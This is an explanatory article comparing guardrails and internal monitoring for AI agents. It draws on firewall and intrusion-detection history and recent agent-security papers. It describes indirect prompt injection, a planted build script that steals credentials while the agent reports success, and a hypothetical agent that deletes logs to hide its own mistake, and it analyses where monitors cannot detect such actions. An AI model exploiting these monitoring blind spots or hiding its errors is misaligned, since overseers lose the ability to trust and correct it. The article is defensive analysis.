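# Guardrails at the Edge and Monitoring Inside: What Network and Host Intrusion Detection Suggest for AI Agents

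## How an agent works, and what firewalls and intrusion detection do

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model outputs an action, and the software carries it out and returns the result, until the task ends. People use agents to write code, browse the web and operate desktop programs, so a mistake or an attack can delete files or leak data, whereas a chatbot would only produce bad text. Developers rely on two kinds of safeguard, guardrails and monitoring. A guardrail uses a fixed rule or another model to check text or actions, and can flag or block them. Monitoring records what the agent does and searches that record for signs of trouble.

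Engineers often explain guardrails and logs of an agent's actions by analogy with computer security. Guardrails are like a firewall, which sits at the edge of a network and blocks unwanted traffic. Logs are like host intrusion detection, which runs on a single computer and looks for attacks there. The analogy implies that checks at the edge miss misbehaviour that starts inside the agent, so somebody has to watch the inside as well. An agent has more than one edge, so whether this plausible claim holds depends heavily on which edge is meant.

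### The agent loop and its three boundaries

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, define agents as hybrids of traditional software and AI models. The division of labour is strict. The model only turns text into more text. Everything else falls to the harness, the software around the model that passes it text, carries out its requests and returns the results. Suppose a user asks an agent on her laptop to correct a phone number in a file:

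1. The harness puts together the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request, and sends all of it to the model.
2. The model's output is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here, one that reads files) and the details it needs (the file's location).
3. The harness reads the file from the disk and adds its contents to the text so far.
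4. The harness sends the longer text back to the model. This time the output is a call to the tool that writes files, with the corrected number.
5. The harness writes the file and adds a confirmation to the text.
6. A third pass through the model produces ordinary prose with no tool call in it. The harness takes this as the final answer, shows it to the user and stops.

A trace is the ordered record of such a run, as a given monitor receives it. The model's output set the sequence "read, then write" during the run, without a programmer having written it down. Kim and colleagues compare this workflow to the code of a traditional program. They also distinguish tools that retrieve information from tools that change something, such as by sending an email or running a command. Larger systems add a memory that lasts between sessions, or use separate models for planning and execution, but the loop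 stays the same.

Text and data cross three different boundaries in the course of a run.

| Boundary | What crosses it | In the phone-number example |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The user's request and the final answer | One message in, one message out |
| Model | All text entering and leaving the model at every step, tool calls and tool results included | Three texts in and three out, containing the file's contents and both tool calls |
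| Machine | Network traffic entering and leaving the computer on which the agent runs | Three encrypted exchanges with the model's provider, if the model runs on remote servers. Reading and writing the file create no traffic of their own |

The differences grow with more powerful tools. Suppose the model outputs a command to run an installation script, and the script starts a dozen programs and downloads files from several servers. The one-line command and whatever the script prints at the end cross the model boundary, while the connections to the servers cross the machine boundary. The programs running and files changing on the machine cross neither, so only a record kept there would contain them.

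For a chatbot without tools, the conversation boundary and the model boundary are effectively the same, since each message leads to one pass through the model and the output is the answer. Kim and colleagues point out that the only line of attack on a simple chatbot runs from the user's input to the model's output. A filter at that shared boundary therefore covers the whole path. When the model can use tools, the two boundaries are no longer the same, and the filter covers only the first and last messages of a run that may have several hundred steps.

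### Guardrails: the kind of check and the place of the check

Guardrails for language models began with chatbots. The simplest is a pattern rule, such as one that blocks any answer containing sixteen digits laid out like a payment card number. The rule takes almost no compute and always produces the same result for the same text, but it misses the number if the model writes the digits as words.

Trained classifiers handle rewording better. Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, is a language model trained to label a user's message or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe against a written list of hazards, such as criminal planning or self-harm. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, from the same year, is a toolkit that lets developers script what should happen at set points. The script can run a classifier on the incoming message, steer away from certain topics, and check the reply before it goes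 out. It can also put checks around the agent's tools.

That last feature matters for the firewall analogy because it shows that the kind of check and its location are separate choices. A pattern rule can run at the conversation boundary and look for card numbers, or at the model boundary and look for tool calls that delete a whole directory. A classifier can judge a single message or the entire trace. Someone who reports that "guardrails failed" may have tested a crude rule in a good location or a capable model in a bad one, and these failures need different fixes.

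By 2026, researchers had moved well beyond filtering conversations. Kim and colleagues found 128 papers on agent security published from 2023 to October 2025, 60 of which proposed defences. Their framework combines defences built on models with defences in the surrounding system, and they argue that protecting single components cannot be enough. The defences companies have installed could be quite different from those researchers have proposed, and probably lag behind them.

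### Firewalls

A firewall controls the traffic that passes between networks, or between a network and one machine. Computers divide what they send into small packets, and the oldest kind of firewall, the packet filter, checks each packet against a list of rules. It looks at the sender's address, the receiver's address, the protocol and the port, a number that generally identifies a service on the receiving machine. One rule might let anyone reach the web server on port 80. The usual advice is to block any packet that no rule permits. *Simple and Flexible Datagram Access Controls for Unix-based Gateways* (Mogul, 1989) gives an early account of packet filtering on gateways, the machines that join networks.

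A pure packet filter ignores a packet's contents and keeps no record of earlier packets. Its rules are static in the strict sense that someone wrote their conditions in advance, and those conditions don't depend on the current task or on what happened earlier.

Later firewalls did more than simple packet filtering. Stateful firewalls keep a table of open connections and drop a packet whose header falsely marks it as part of one. Application firewalls read the content too, for instance to stop emails with a forbidden type of attachment. Many also filter outgoing traffic, which can keep an infected machine from attacking others. By the end of the 2000s, few firewalls on sale were pure packet filters. So the argument that guardrails must be weak because firewalls are static is based on a mistake about the history of firewalls.

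### Audit trails

Looking for security problems inside the machine goes back at least to James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), written under a contract to improve security auditing on a client's mainframes. The client already kept audit trails, which recorded who ran each job and which files it used. Such records existed mainly for billing, and their main security use was to detect unauthorised access to files. The study proposed using the same data to work out each user's normal habits (hours of work, length of sessions, programs and files used) and to report departures from them to a security officer.

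It also ranked insiders by how hard they are to catch. A masquerader uses somebody else's password, so their activity adds to the owner's and should show up as odd hours or unusual volume. A legitimate user who misuses their own access is harder to find, because the session may look entirely normal. According to the study, no satisfactory statistical method would catch small abuses, such as an employee printing Snoopy calendars. The clandestine user is the hardest to catch. This user has seized control of the operating system and can work below the level at which the machine writes its audit records, or suppress them. The study proposed spreading the recording over several independent components, so that an intruder would have to subvert all of them.

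Dorothy Denning turned the approach into a general model in 1986 and 1987, using statistical profiles of how each user or program normally behaves, and many later systems built on it. Lunt (1988), in *Automated Audit Trail Analysis and Intrusion Detection*, justified such work on the grounds that no combination of technologies can keep legitimate users from abusing their authority, which leaves auditing as the last line of defence. Bishop (1989), in *A Model of Security Monitoring*, distinguished logging (recording information) from auditing (analysing it). This distinction is easy to overlook with agents. A harness that saves every tool call is logging, but nobody is monitoring the agent until a person or a program reads the log.

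### Network and host intrusion detection

The US standards institute NIST later set out the vocabulary that the field still uses. Scarfone and Mell (2007), in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, define intrusion detection as monitoring the events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs of possible incidents, by which they mean violations, or imminent threats of violation, of security policy. A detection system raises an alert. A prevention system can also try to stop the activity. (NIST drafted a revision in 2012 but retired it, and no final version came of it.)

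Network intrusion detection looks for attacks in traffic passing a point on a network, most often near the border with another network. A sensor in the path of the traffic can block it, while one that receives a copy can do little more than report. Host intrusion detection looks for attacks in activity recorded on the computer itself, including running processes, system logs, and changes to files and settings. Some host products add a layer of code that intercepts system calls, which are programs' requests to the core of the operating system, and can refuse a request before it takes effect. Others read the logs afterwards and can only report. Security manuals call the software on the host an "agent", but the term "host sensor" avoids confusion with AI agents.

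One method that either type can use is signature detection, which compares events with patterns of known attacks. Scarfone and Mell give the example of an email attachment named "freepics.exe", a mark of a particular piece of malware, and note that renaming it "freepics2.exe" is enough to evade the signature. Simple signatures also cannot connect one event with another, so they miss an attack in which no single step looks wrong.

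An anomaly detection system observes ordinary activity for some days or weeks, builds a profile of it and reports large departures from that profile. If web browsing normally takes up 13% of a network's capacity and suddenly takes far more, the system alerts an administrator. This method can catch attacks that nobody has described before, but it produces many false alarms. For example, a monthly maintenance job may be missing from the profile and set off an alert. And if the profile keeps adjusting to new activity, an attacker can get malicious activity accepted as normal by increasing it slowly enough.

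Scarfone and Mell describe a further method, stateful protocol analysis, that fits neither description. Its rules are fixed in advance but depend on what has already happened in the session. In a file-transfer session, for example, most commands are suspicious before the user has logged in and harmless afterwards. Fixed rules can therefore take history into account, which the contrast between "static" guardrails and "adaptive" monitors can obscure. Both network and host products commonly combine several of these methods, so in computer security too, a sensor's location does not determine how it works.

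### The trade between network and host

An earlier guide, NIST's *Intrusion Detection Systems* of 2001, describes the advantages and disadvantages of each position. A few well-placed network sensors can cover a large network. They run only detection software, which makes them easier to secure, and many can operate without an attacker knowing they are there. An intruder who has taken over one computer cannot easily switch off a sensor elsewhere on the network. However, the sensor receives only traffic. It cannot analyse encrypted content, and it usually detects that someone tried an attack but not whether the attack worked.

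A host sensor can show which process and user were involved in an attempted attack and whether it succeeded. It can also read data before encryption or after decryption. But administrators have to set it up on every machine, it uses that machine's computing power, and an attacker who gains control of the machine may disable it. The first detection systems ran on the mainframes they protected because a second computer cost too much. Once workstations became cheap, designers moved the analysis to separate machines, partly to protect it from attackers who had taken over the mainframe.

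Scarfone and Mell observe that even a sensor on the host can accurately record that a system file was replaced without showing whether this was an attack or routine maintenance. They recommend combining network and host detection in most environments.

The 2001 guide treats systems that read a single application's log as a separate kind of host monitoring. These systems are the best placed to notice authorised users who exceed their authority, because that kind of abuse tends to show in how the user, data and application interact. They are also easier to attack, since the operating system protects its own audit trail better than it protects application logs, and they usually miss tampering with the underlying software. The log of tool calls that an agent's harness writes is more like an application log than a record of system calls, although people tend to use "host monitoring" for both.

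### Three sources of harm

To understand the claim that edge checks miss what starts inside an agent, readers need to know where harm can start. It can come from a hostile user, who asks for something harmful or slips instructions into an otherwise innocent request. It can come from hostile text that the agent reads during the task, such as a web page or tool description in which an attacker has planted instructions. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Harm can also come from the agent's own choice or error, without an attacker, as when a user asks an agent to free up disk space and it deletes the only copy of a backup.

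Kim and colleagues also divide threats into three, but differently. Their user-level adversary is a hostile user, their external adversary plants hostile text or data, and their "internal adversary" is an attacker who has poisoned the model or its memory. This scheme leaves out an agent that does damage unprompted. The omission is reasonable for a survey of attacks, but it means that a defence can do well against all three adversaries and remain untested on the agent's own mistakes. Older security writing did cover such cases. Scarfone and Mell count authorised users who misuse their privileges among the causes of incidents, along with innocent slips, such as mistyping an address and trying to connect to the wrong computer.

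The sources differ in where the first evidence appears. A hostile user's request crosses the conversation boundary. Hostile text on a web page enters at the model boundary, inside a tool result, so a filter on the user's messages never receives it. When the agent itself chooses badly, there may be no hostile input at any boundary, and a check can use only the agent's output and actions. This last case is the strongest reason to take the call for inside monitoring seriously. Some checks at an edge can still be useful, because a bad action can cross the model boundary as a tool call or the machine boundary as traffic.

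Kim and colleagues borrow from older practice. They organise defences by the principle of defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one failure is not fatal, and they look for ways to adapt traditional tools such as isolation and access control. They also point out that traditional software mostly follows sequences a programmer laid down, while an agent's sequence of actions changes with the task and with whatever it reads along the way. This difference is a reason not to copy intrusion detection too directly, because anomaly detection since 1980 has relied on users and programs having habits. An agent may have none, since it might correct a phone number in the morning and rebuild a database in the afternoon.

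## What a monitor can and cannot decide from where it stands

An agent without habits is a problem for anomaly detection in particular. Every kind of detection has a more basic limit, because a monitor can use only the record that reaches it. If a harmless run and a harmful run leave the same record where the monitor sits, no detector there can tell them apart, whether it is a pattern rule or the best model available.

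### The projection argument

Let t be a full run, including the user's request, the model's text, the programs that start, the files they open and the network traffic. Let O(t) be the part of t that reaches a particular monitor, called its projection of the run. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes on checking programs while they run, gives a small example in which p happens in the first step, p and e happen together in the second, and r happens in the third. A monitor that can observe only p and r records p, p, r. It would record the same sequence if e had never happened, so if e is the harmful event, the monitor cannot detect it.

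A monitor's verdict on a run t depends only on what it receives, O(t), so we can write the verdict as f(O(t)). If O(t₁) = O(t₂), then f(O(t₁)) = f(O(t₂)). If t₁ is harmless and t₂ is harmful, the monitor must then either flag both, which is a false alarm on t₁, or flag neither and miss t₂. This holds for any f. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the chance of an alarm is still the same for both runs.

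*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) proves the converse for agents as well. An error-free monitor exists at a given point if and only if any two possible runs with the same projection require the same verdict. The "if" half guarantees only that a correct rule exists, and finding it may still be very hard. But if a monitor misjudges a harmful run, and no possible harmless run would leave the same record, the fault lies in the monitor's rule and not in its location. The condition covers only possible runs, so a thin record may be enough once a company has ruled out a class of harmful runs, for example by cutting its build machines off from the internet.

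Real runs rarely match byte for byte, so a statistical version is more useful. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that any given set of information limits how good a tradeoff a monitor can achieve between blocking harmless actions and missing harmful ones, even if it combines several rules. Richer information never makes the best achievable tradeoff worse, but it doesn't always improve it. The proof assumes that the monitor's decisions don't change the information it receives, which is often false for agents because a blocked agent tries something else.

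A monitor may also be unable to decide because the agent hasn't yet come across the decisive fact. *The Agent Knew* (2026) considers pairs of situations that differ in one such fact, for example whether a backup is the only copy. Until the agent comes across that fact, its context is the same in both situations, and so are the model's internal activations, which are computed from the context. Any monitor that reads the context or the activations, even one inside the model, therefore scores 0.5 at separating the two situations, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The paper's remedy is a check that fetches the missing fact before the agent acts.

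### Three runs and four places to watch

Suppose a user asks an agent to build a software project and report whether it worked.

1. The agent calls a tool to read the project's instructions, which say to run a script named build.sh.
2. It calls another tool to run the script.
3. The script compiles the project. It also opens the file that holds the user's cloud credentials, connects to an outside server and sends the credentials there.
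4. The tool returns "build ok".
5. The agent reports success.

Somebody planted the extra lines in build.sh, and the agent ran the script without reading it. Only a request and a truthful report cross the conversation boundary, and only the instructions, the command to run the script, and its output, "build ok", cross the model boundary. A clean copy of build.sh would produce exactly the same text at both boundaries, so no filter at either one could catch the theft.

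A sensor in the kernel, the operating system's core, can record the script opening the credentials file and then connecting to an outside address. A sensor at the machine boundary can record only the connection's address, timing and amount of data sent, because the content is encrypted.

The kernel record is the best of the four in this run, but like the others, it can also match harmless activity. Some build scripts read credentials to log in to a server and download a component. If a thief collects stolen data at an address that legitimate scripts also use, the theft and a legitimate download can leave kernel records that look the same. Programs usually encrypt data before passing it to the kernel, so the sensor can't easily confirm that the data leaving the machine is the data the script just read.

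These answers would be different if the agent had read build.sh before running it, or had written the script itself. The harmful lines would then have crossed the model boundary as plain text, and a monitor there could have flagged them before the script ran.

Suppose an agent works on a customer database through a remote service. A user asks it to correct an address, and it instead calls the tool that deletes the record. This mistake is easier to see at the edge than inside the machine, because the tool's name and the record number cross the model boundary unencrypted. The kernel record contains only another encrypted exchange with a service that the agent contacts all day, and a harmless lookup would look much the same.

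In the last run, the user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes a folder of old logs. In one version it picks the folder for its size, and in the other because the logs would reveal an earlier mistake. The request, tool calls, file deletions and traffic are identical, so a monitor can't tell the two versions apart from any record of actions. The text the model wrote for itself before acting might show the difference, if it reflects the real reason.

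| Place | Build script steals credentials | Agent deletes a record through a remote service | Agent deletes logs to hide a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation boundary | Request, report of success | Request for a correction, final answer | Same as the innocent version |
| Model boundary | Instructions, command to run the script, "build ok" | Name of the deletion tool and the record number | Same as the innocent version |
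| Kernel | Script opens the credentials file and connects to an outside address | Encrypted exchange with the usual service | Same as the innocent version |
| Machine boundary | Encrypted connection to an outside address | Encrypted exchange with the usual service | Same as the innocent version |

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) compares what real products can inspect from different positions. A gateway between the harness and its tool servers receives the full content of the calls that pass through it. A check in the harness has the tool's name, its arguments and the context of the session. A kernel sensor has file paths, network addresses and the history of processes, but it has no record of which tool or session an event belongs to. It also picks up programs unrelated to the agent.

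Combining monitoring positions helps only if someone joins their records. Ferrando tested a rule that an agent may send a report on an incident only after approval for that same incident. Approvals and reports passed through different interfaces. Seven scripted scenarios included eight attempts to send a report, six unsafe and two safe, and a monitor with events from both interfaces made no errors. When Ferrando removed the label that tied each event to an incident, the monitor accepted approval for one incident as approval for a report on another. With events from the reporting interface alone, the monitor had no record of any approval and blocked both safe reports. The test produced both errors that the projection argument predicts, a miss and a false alarm, but it was small and no language model chose the actions, so it gives no error rate for real use.

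A monitor can sometimes infer an action's purpose from context. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, gives the example of an agent deleting database records, which looks dangerous until one learns that the user asked it to "clean up my test data". Ray tested whether models could use such context with 123 pairs of tool calls. The action and instruction text were identical within each pair, and only the source of the instruction differed, being either the user or a tool's output. A judge that scores the action alone gets 50% by design. When the context was included, only the largest of three models made much use of it. That model, with 7 billion parameters, rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 96.7% of pairs (counting ties as half), compared with 56.1% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 50% for one with half a billion.

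### Fixed or adaptive, edge or inside

The projection argument is about a check's location, not its method. Here, a check is fixed if its condition does not depend on the current task or earlier events, and adaptive if it does or if the check learns from past runs. Either kind can be placed at an edge or inside.

| | At an edge | Inside |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | A firewall that blocks every outgoing connection except to listed addresses | A kernel rule that stops the agent from deleting anything in one folder |
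| **Adaptive** | A model that compares what the agent does with the user's goal | A monitor that has learned from past runs which states tend to lead to danger |

Toyoda and colleagues describe products of both edge types. The kernel rule comes from *ActPlane* (2026), a system that enforces rules on agents through the operating system. *ProbGuard* (2025), an example of the learned monitor, reduces the agent's situation to a limited set of states and estimates from recorded runs how likely each state is to follow another. It raises an alert when the estimated probability of staying safe drops below a threshold. Its test cases were self-driving cars and household robots.

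Replacing a fixed check with an adaptive one does not change O(t). In the build run, a model that compares tool calls with the user's goal receives a command to run the build script, and that command fits the goal. The crude firewall rule would have stopped the theft if the thief's server was not on the allowlist.

Many checks in use fall between the two types. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the defences that ship with such agents are mostly rule-based, though some keep track of earlier events. Tracking these events lets a rule enforce more, but only up to a point.

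### What watching one run allows

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, concluded that a mechanism that watches the steps of a single run and can halt it can enforce only safety properties. He counted firewalls and most operating system protections among such mechanisms. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Any run that breaks it does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation.

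In the proof, the mechanism sees only one run, so the policy must judge each run by itself. The mechanism also can't see future steps. If the run so far would violate the policy, the mechanism must stop it, even if later steps might have made up for the violation, because the run could end at any moment. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. A policy that meets all of these conditions is a safety property.

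"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails the test because, after any finite wait, the confirmation may still come. Ray points out that a mechanism could enforce this policy if it could hold the payment back until the confirmation arrived. A check that can only allow or refuse an irreversible payment cannot enforce it. Changing the policy to "within ten steps" makes it a safety property that a monitor can enforce by halting the run. "Within ten seconds" is also a safety property, but Schneider notes that no monitor can stop the clock. So although every policy a monitor can enforce by halting the run is a safety property, not every safety property can be enforced this way.

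Safety properties can depend on what a program did earlier. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It starts in the first, where sending is allowed, and moves to the second when the program reads a file. From then on, it halts the program if the program tries to send a message.

The common instruction "run the tests before committing" (saving a change to the project's history) works the same way. A rule that checks only the commit command can't enforce it, because the command is identical whether or not the tests ran. Recording that the tests ran at some point isn't enough either, since the agent may have edited the code afterwards. In ActPlane, the instruction therefore means that the tests must have finished successfully after the latest edit. In a two-state version, a successful test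 run moves the monitor to "tested", any edit moves it back to "untested", and only "tested" permits a commit. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system for writing agent rules that a computer can check mathematically, has separate operators for "this happened once" and "this has held since". This instruction needs the second operator, to check that there has been no edit since a successful test.

A monitor's memory can make a large difference. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. Without a guard, the model exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose left 20 violations in 60 runs, while one that kept a running total left none and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4,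 never exceeded the limit even without a guard. The guard that worked had the right limit written into it, so the test favoured it.

A rule with memory still depends on complete records. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways of sending a message, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the rule will miss any it doesn't list. In the build run, a rule against network connections after reading credentials would never fire if applied to tool calls, because the script did both without a tool call.

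### Why information flow is harder

Some policies concern what an outsider can learn, and a monitor cannot decide whether these hold by remembering one run. Schneider explains that whether information flows from x to y depends partly on what y would have been in other possible runs, which a single run does not show.

Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that is allowed to reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slot is a confidential interview and it offers slot 11. The user's free times are the same in both runs, so the difference in the offers depends on why the user is busy. The paper proves that no monitor that checks one run at a time can detect such violations without also raising false alarms. This follows almost at once from the definition, because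 every run complies with the policy when taken alone.

In the same paper's experiment, nine language models judged the steps of these runs one at a time, in 30 trials each. Eight never blocked a step, and Kimi-K2.6 blocked one in 3 trials, close to its rate on harmless runs. All nine blocked an obvious leak every time, so general leniency doesn't explain the result. When the researchers showed them both runs together, eight flagged the violation in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17. The single steps contained no evidence of the violation, so missing it there doesn't show a weakness in the models.

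That leaves three options. A designer can accept false alarms, for instance by blocking every disclosure once the assistant has read something private. Auditors can run the agent repeatedly, changing only the secret, though if the model's output is partly random, this gives statistical evidence rather than proof. The designer can also withhold the secret from whatever part of the system writes the offer, which prevents the leak without any need to detect it. This last option seems the most attractive where the task allows it.

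### Checking every access

Since the early 1970s, security engineers have called the ideal checkpoint a reference monitor. Every time a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the reference monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. It must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

Ferrando's conditions for prevention in agents are a modern version of the requirement that no access bypass the check. Every action with an effect must pass through a checkpoint. Checks and effects must happen one at a time, so that the monitor evaluates the true history. The check must reject every action that would break the policy, and a rejection must stop the action. If these conditions hold, no completed sequence of actions violates the policy. A single unchecked route removes this guarantee, and Toyoda and colleagues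 measured several routes around checks on tool calls.

A monitor that judges requests by an agent's history needs a rule for whether blocked requests count as part of that history. If the monitor enters a permanent "violation" state when the agent asks for something without approval, it blocks that request but also rejects every later one, including proper ones. Resetting the monitor after each rejection doesn't fix this, because a reset can erase approvals that still count. Ferrando keeps blocked attempts in the audit record but judges new requests against the actions that took effect.

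Guardrails built on language models have trouble meeting the demand for complete analysis, because nobody can test a large model on every possible input. LEANGUARD's rules do much better, since the definitions that run as code are the same ones used in the proofs. But the proofs cover only what the rules can express, and a fallible judge still has to decide questions such as whether an email contains confidential information.

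### Rare harm and false alarms

Even a well-placed monitor with a complete record has to find a few bad actions among many harmless ones. Suppose an organisation's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, 20 of them bad. Suppose also that a monitor catches 95% of the bad actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones.

- True alarms: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- False alarms: 0.001 × 999,980 ≈ 1,000
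- Share of alarms that are true: 19 / 1,019 ≈ 1.9%

A reviewer will go through more than fifty alarms for each real problem. For half the alarms to be true, there can be only 19 false ones a day. That is a false-alarm rate of about 0.0019% (19 / 999,980), or one in roughly 53,000 harmless actions. Better detection hardly helps, because catching all 20 bad actions instead of 19 raises the share of true alarms only from 1.9% to 2.0%.

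The proportions come from *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000). Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen workstations that produced 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records. He put the limit of what operators would tolerate at about half of all alarms being false, and thought even this generous. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would have stopped trusting the device by that point. No one had yet run such experiments on intrusion detection, so the figure is based on evidence from other industries.

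A rate of 0.1% would already be very good for current judges of agent behaviour. Ray put a small language model in front of an agent's tool calls and ran 949 test episodes. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the model blocked 78% of all calls, and the agent's success rate on its assigned tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The tests contained far more attacks than ordinary work would, and the blocking threshold was strict, so other settings would give a different balance.

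Adding sensors can make true alarms harder to find. Suppose a kernel sensor writes 50 records for each of the million actions. At the same 0.1% false-alarm rate per record, reviewers would face about 50,000 false alarms a day. If only one of the 50 records revealed a bad action, the share of alarms that were true would drop to about 0.04%. Ray's result that more information never worsens the best possible rule still holds, because that rule could ignore the useless records, but somebody has to find it first. Axelsson expected the problem to grow, since faster computers write more audit data while the number of intrusions need not rise as quickly.

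Bad cases are less rare when a monitor judges whole runs instead of single actions. If the million actions make up 10,000 runs of 100 actions each, and the 20 bad actions fall in 20 different runs, then one run in 500 is bad. A monitor that caught 95% of bad runs and raised a false alarm on 0.1% of good ones would produce 19 true alarms and about 10 false ones a day. One person could handle that workload, but a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run is much stricter than 0.1% per action. A monitor that checked each action separately, with a 0.1% false alarm rate and independent errors, would raise at least one false alarm in about 9.5% of harmless runs, or about 950 runs a day.

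## What decades of intrusion detection research measured

Those examples used assumed error rates to keep the arithmetic simple. Researchers have been measuring actual error rates since the 1990s, some with network traffic, some with host records, and a few with both. Their results are the best evidence on whether monitoring the inside of a system replaces monitoring its edge or adds to it.

### A profile built from system calls

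An attack that takes over a program usually makes it send requests to the operating system in an unusual order. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, used this to build a simple host detector. They looked only at programs running as root, with full control of the machine, because these can do the most damage and tend to behave in a limited number of ways.

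The method records which system calls follow each other within a short distance. Suppose a normal run of a program produces these eight calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

With a distance of three, the profile lists what came one, two and three places after each call. One place after "open" there was "read" or "getrlimit". Two places after it there was only "mmap", and three places after it "mmap" or "close". The other calls get lists of the same kind. Now suppose a later run has "open" where the fourth call used to be "mmap":

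open, read, mmap, open, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

Four pairs in this run are missing from the profile:

- "open" three places after "open"
- "open" two places after "read"
- "open" directly after "open"
- "getrlimit" two places after "open"

A run of L calls contains k(L − (k+1)/2) pairs of calls that are at most k apart. Here L is 8 and k is 3, which gives 3 × (8 − 2) = 18 pairs, so the mismatch is 4/18, or 22%. The method ignores everything else about the calls, including which files they open.

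The main test was sendmail, a program that delivers email. The researchers sent 112 artificial messages designed to cover its normal uses, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but a profile of only about 1,500 entries. When they compared other common programs with this profile, 5% to 32% of the pairs didn't match. Attacks on sendmail stood out less. With the longest window tested, 11 calls, the mismatch rate was 5.2% for an attack that gave a local user root access, between 1.7% and 5.3% for several runs of another, and only 0.3% for a third.

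A forwarding loop, a harmless fault in which two accounts keep sending each other the same mail, scored 2.3%. Any threshold low enough to catch the attack that scored 0.3% would also have flagged the loop. The researchers didn't set a threshold or report a false-alarm rate, and they had kept adding to the profile until their normal messages produced no mismatches. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, later collected normal behaviour from live use as well.

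Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss an intruder who logs in with another user's password, because the programs running as root would behave normally. Later work showed that attackers can also imitate a program's normal behaviour on the host.

### Network and host detectors against the same attacks

In the largest early comparison, DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to test the detectors DARPA was funding. The laboratory built a small network that imitated an Air Force base, used software to simulate hundreds of users, attacked the network, and recorded the activity. Research groups received the recordings and returned lists of alerts.

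In the 1998 round, the best systems caught more than 60% of probes (scans for weaknesses) and of attacks in which an ordinary user gains root access. They caught roughly 80% of the denial-of-service attacks and break-ins by outsiders that had also appeared in the training data, but under 25% of the new ones.

The 1999 round was larger and is more informative about vantage points. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues) reports on 18 systems from eight groups, tested with more than 200 attacks of 58 types. Most systems used recorded network traffic, detailed audit records from a machine running the Solaris operating system, or both. The Linux machine produced no comparable audit records. The table gives the score of the best system for each kind of attack, at no more than ten false alarms a day.

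| Kind of attack | Solaris, with detailed audit records | Linux, without them |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 63% | 84% |
| Probe | 60% | 60% |
| Outsider gains access to the machine | 50% | 64% |
| Ordinary user gains root access | 100% | No system above 40% |
| Theft of protected files | 100% | No system above 40% |

Network data gave the best results for denial of service and probes, while host data gave the best results for the last two rows on Solaris. The two machines faced different attacks and the numbers were small (11 root attacks on Solaris and 10 on Linux), so this isn't a clean experiment. But the gap is very large and appears where one would expect.

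Some attackers worked from the victim machine's own keyboard and created no network traffic. Systems detected these attacks well only on Solaris, using its audit records. This illustrates the projection argument, since a network sensor had nothing to analyse.

The laboratory also disguised some root attacks to get past network detectors. In one version, the attacker added extra letters after every character of the attack script, sent it as an ordinary file transfer, and restored it on the victim machine. Network detectors did much worse on disguised attacks, but host detectors on Solaris still caught them, presumably because the script had to run in its original form.

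Two of the systems combined network and host data. The evaluators scored each system only on attacks it was designed to detect.

| System | Data | Attacks in scope | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-1 | Network and host | 169 | 85 (50%) |
| Expert-2 | Network and host | 173 | 81 (47%) |
| DMine | Network | 102 | 41 (40%) |
| Forensics | Nightly scan of the Solaris file system | 27 | 15 (56%) |

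The combined systems found about twice as many attacks as the network system, mainly because they could look for many more. Their success rate on the attacks they looked for was only somewhat higher. Different teams built these systems with different methods, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the extra data. They do suggest that a second source of data mostly widens the range of attacks a system can look for.

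Many failures were unrelated to vantage point. Average detection fell from 72% for old, undisguised attacks to 19% for new ones, and every system missed all instances of ten attack types. Two of the poorly detected types left clear evidence in the network traffic, but nobody had written a rule for them. The groups had audit records from Windows NT, which was new to the evaluation that year, but little experience reading them. A later analysis found that signatures applied to those records could have caught all but two of the Windows NT attack types.

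A companion paper, *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000), offers a way to predict misses without running a test. An analyst lists the traces an attack leaves, then checks whether the detector receives them and extracts the features it needs. The detector will miss the attack if either check fails, and may miss it even if both succeed, depending on how much the attack resembles normal activity.

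### What survives the criticism of the DARPA data

McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, argued that there was no public evidence that the artificial background traffic would set off about as many false alarms as real traffic does. The evaluators needed that evidence because false alarms come from harmless traffic. Real networks also carry a lot of odd but harmless traffic, such as malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written software, and McHugh found no sign that the simulation included it.

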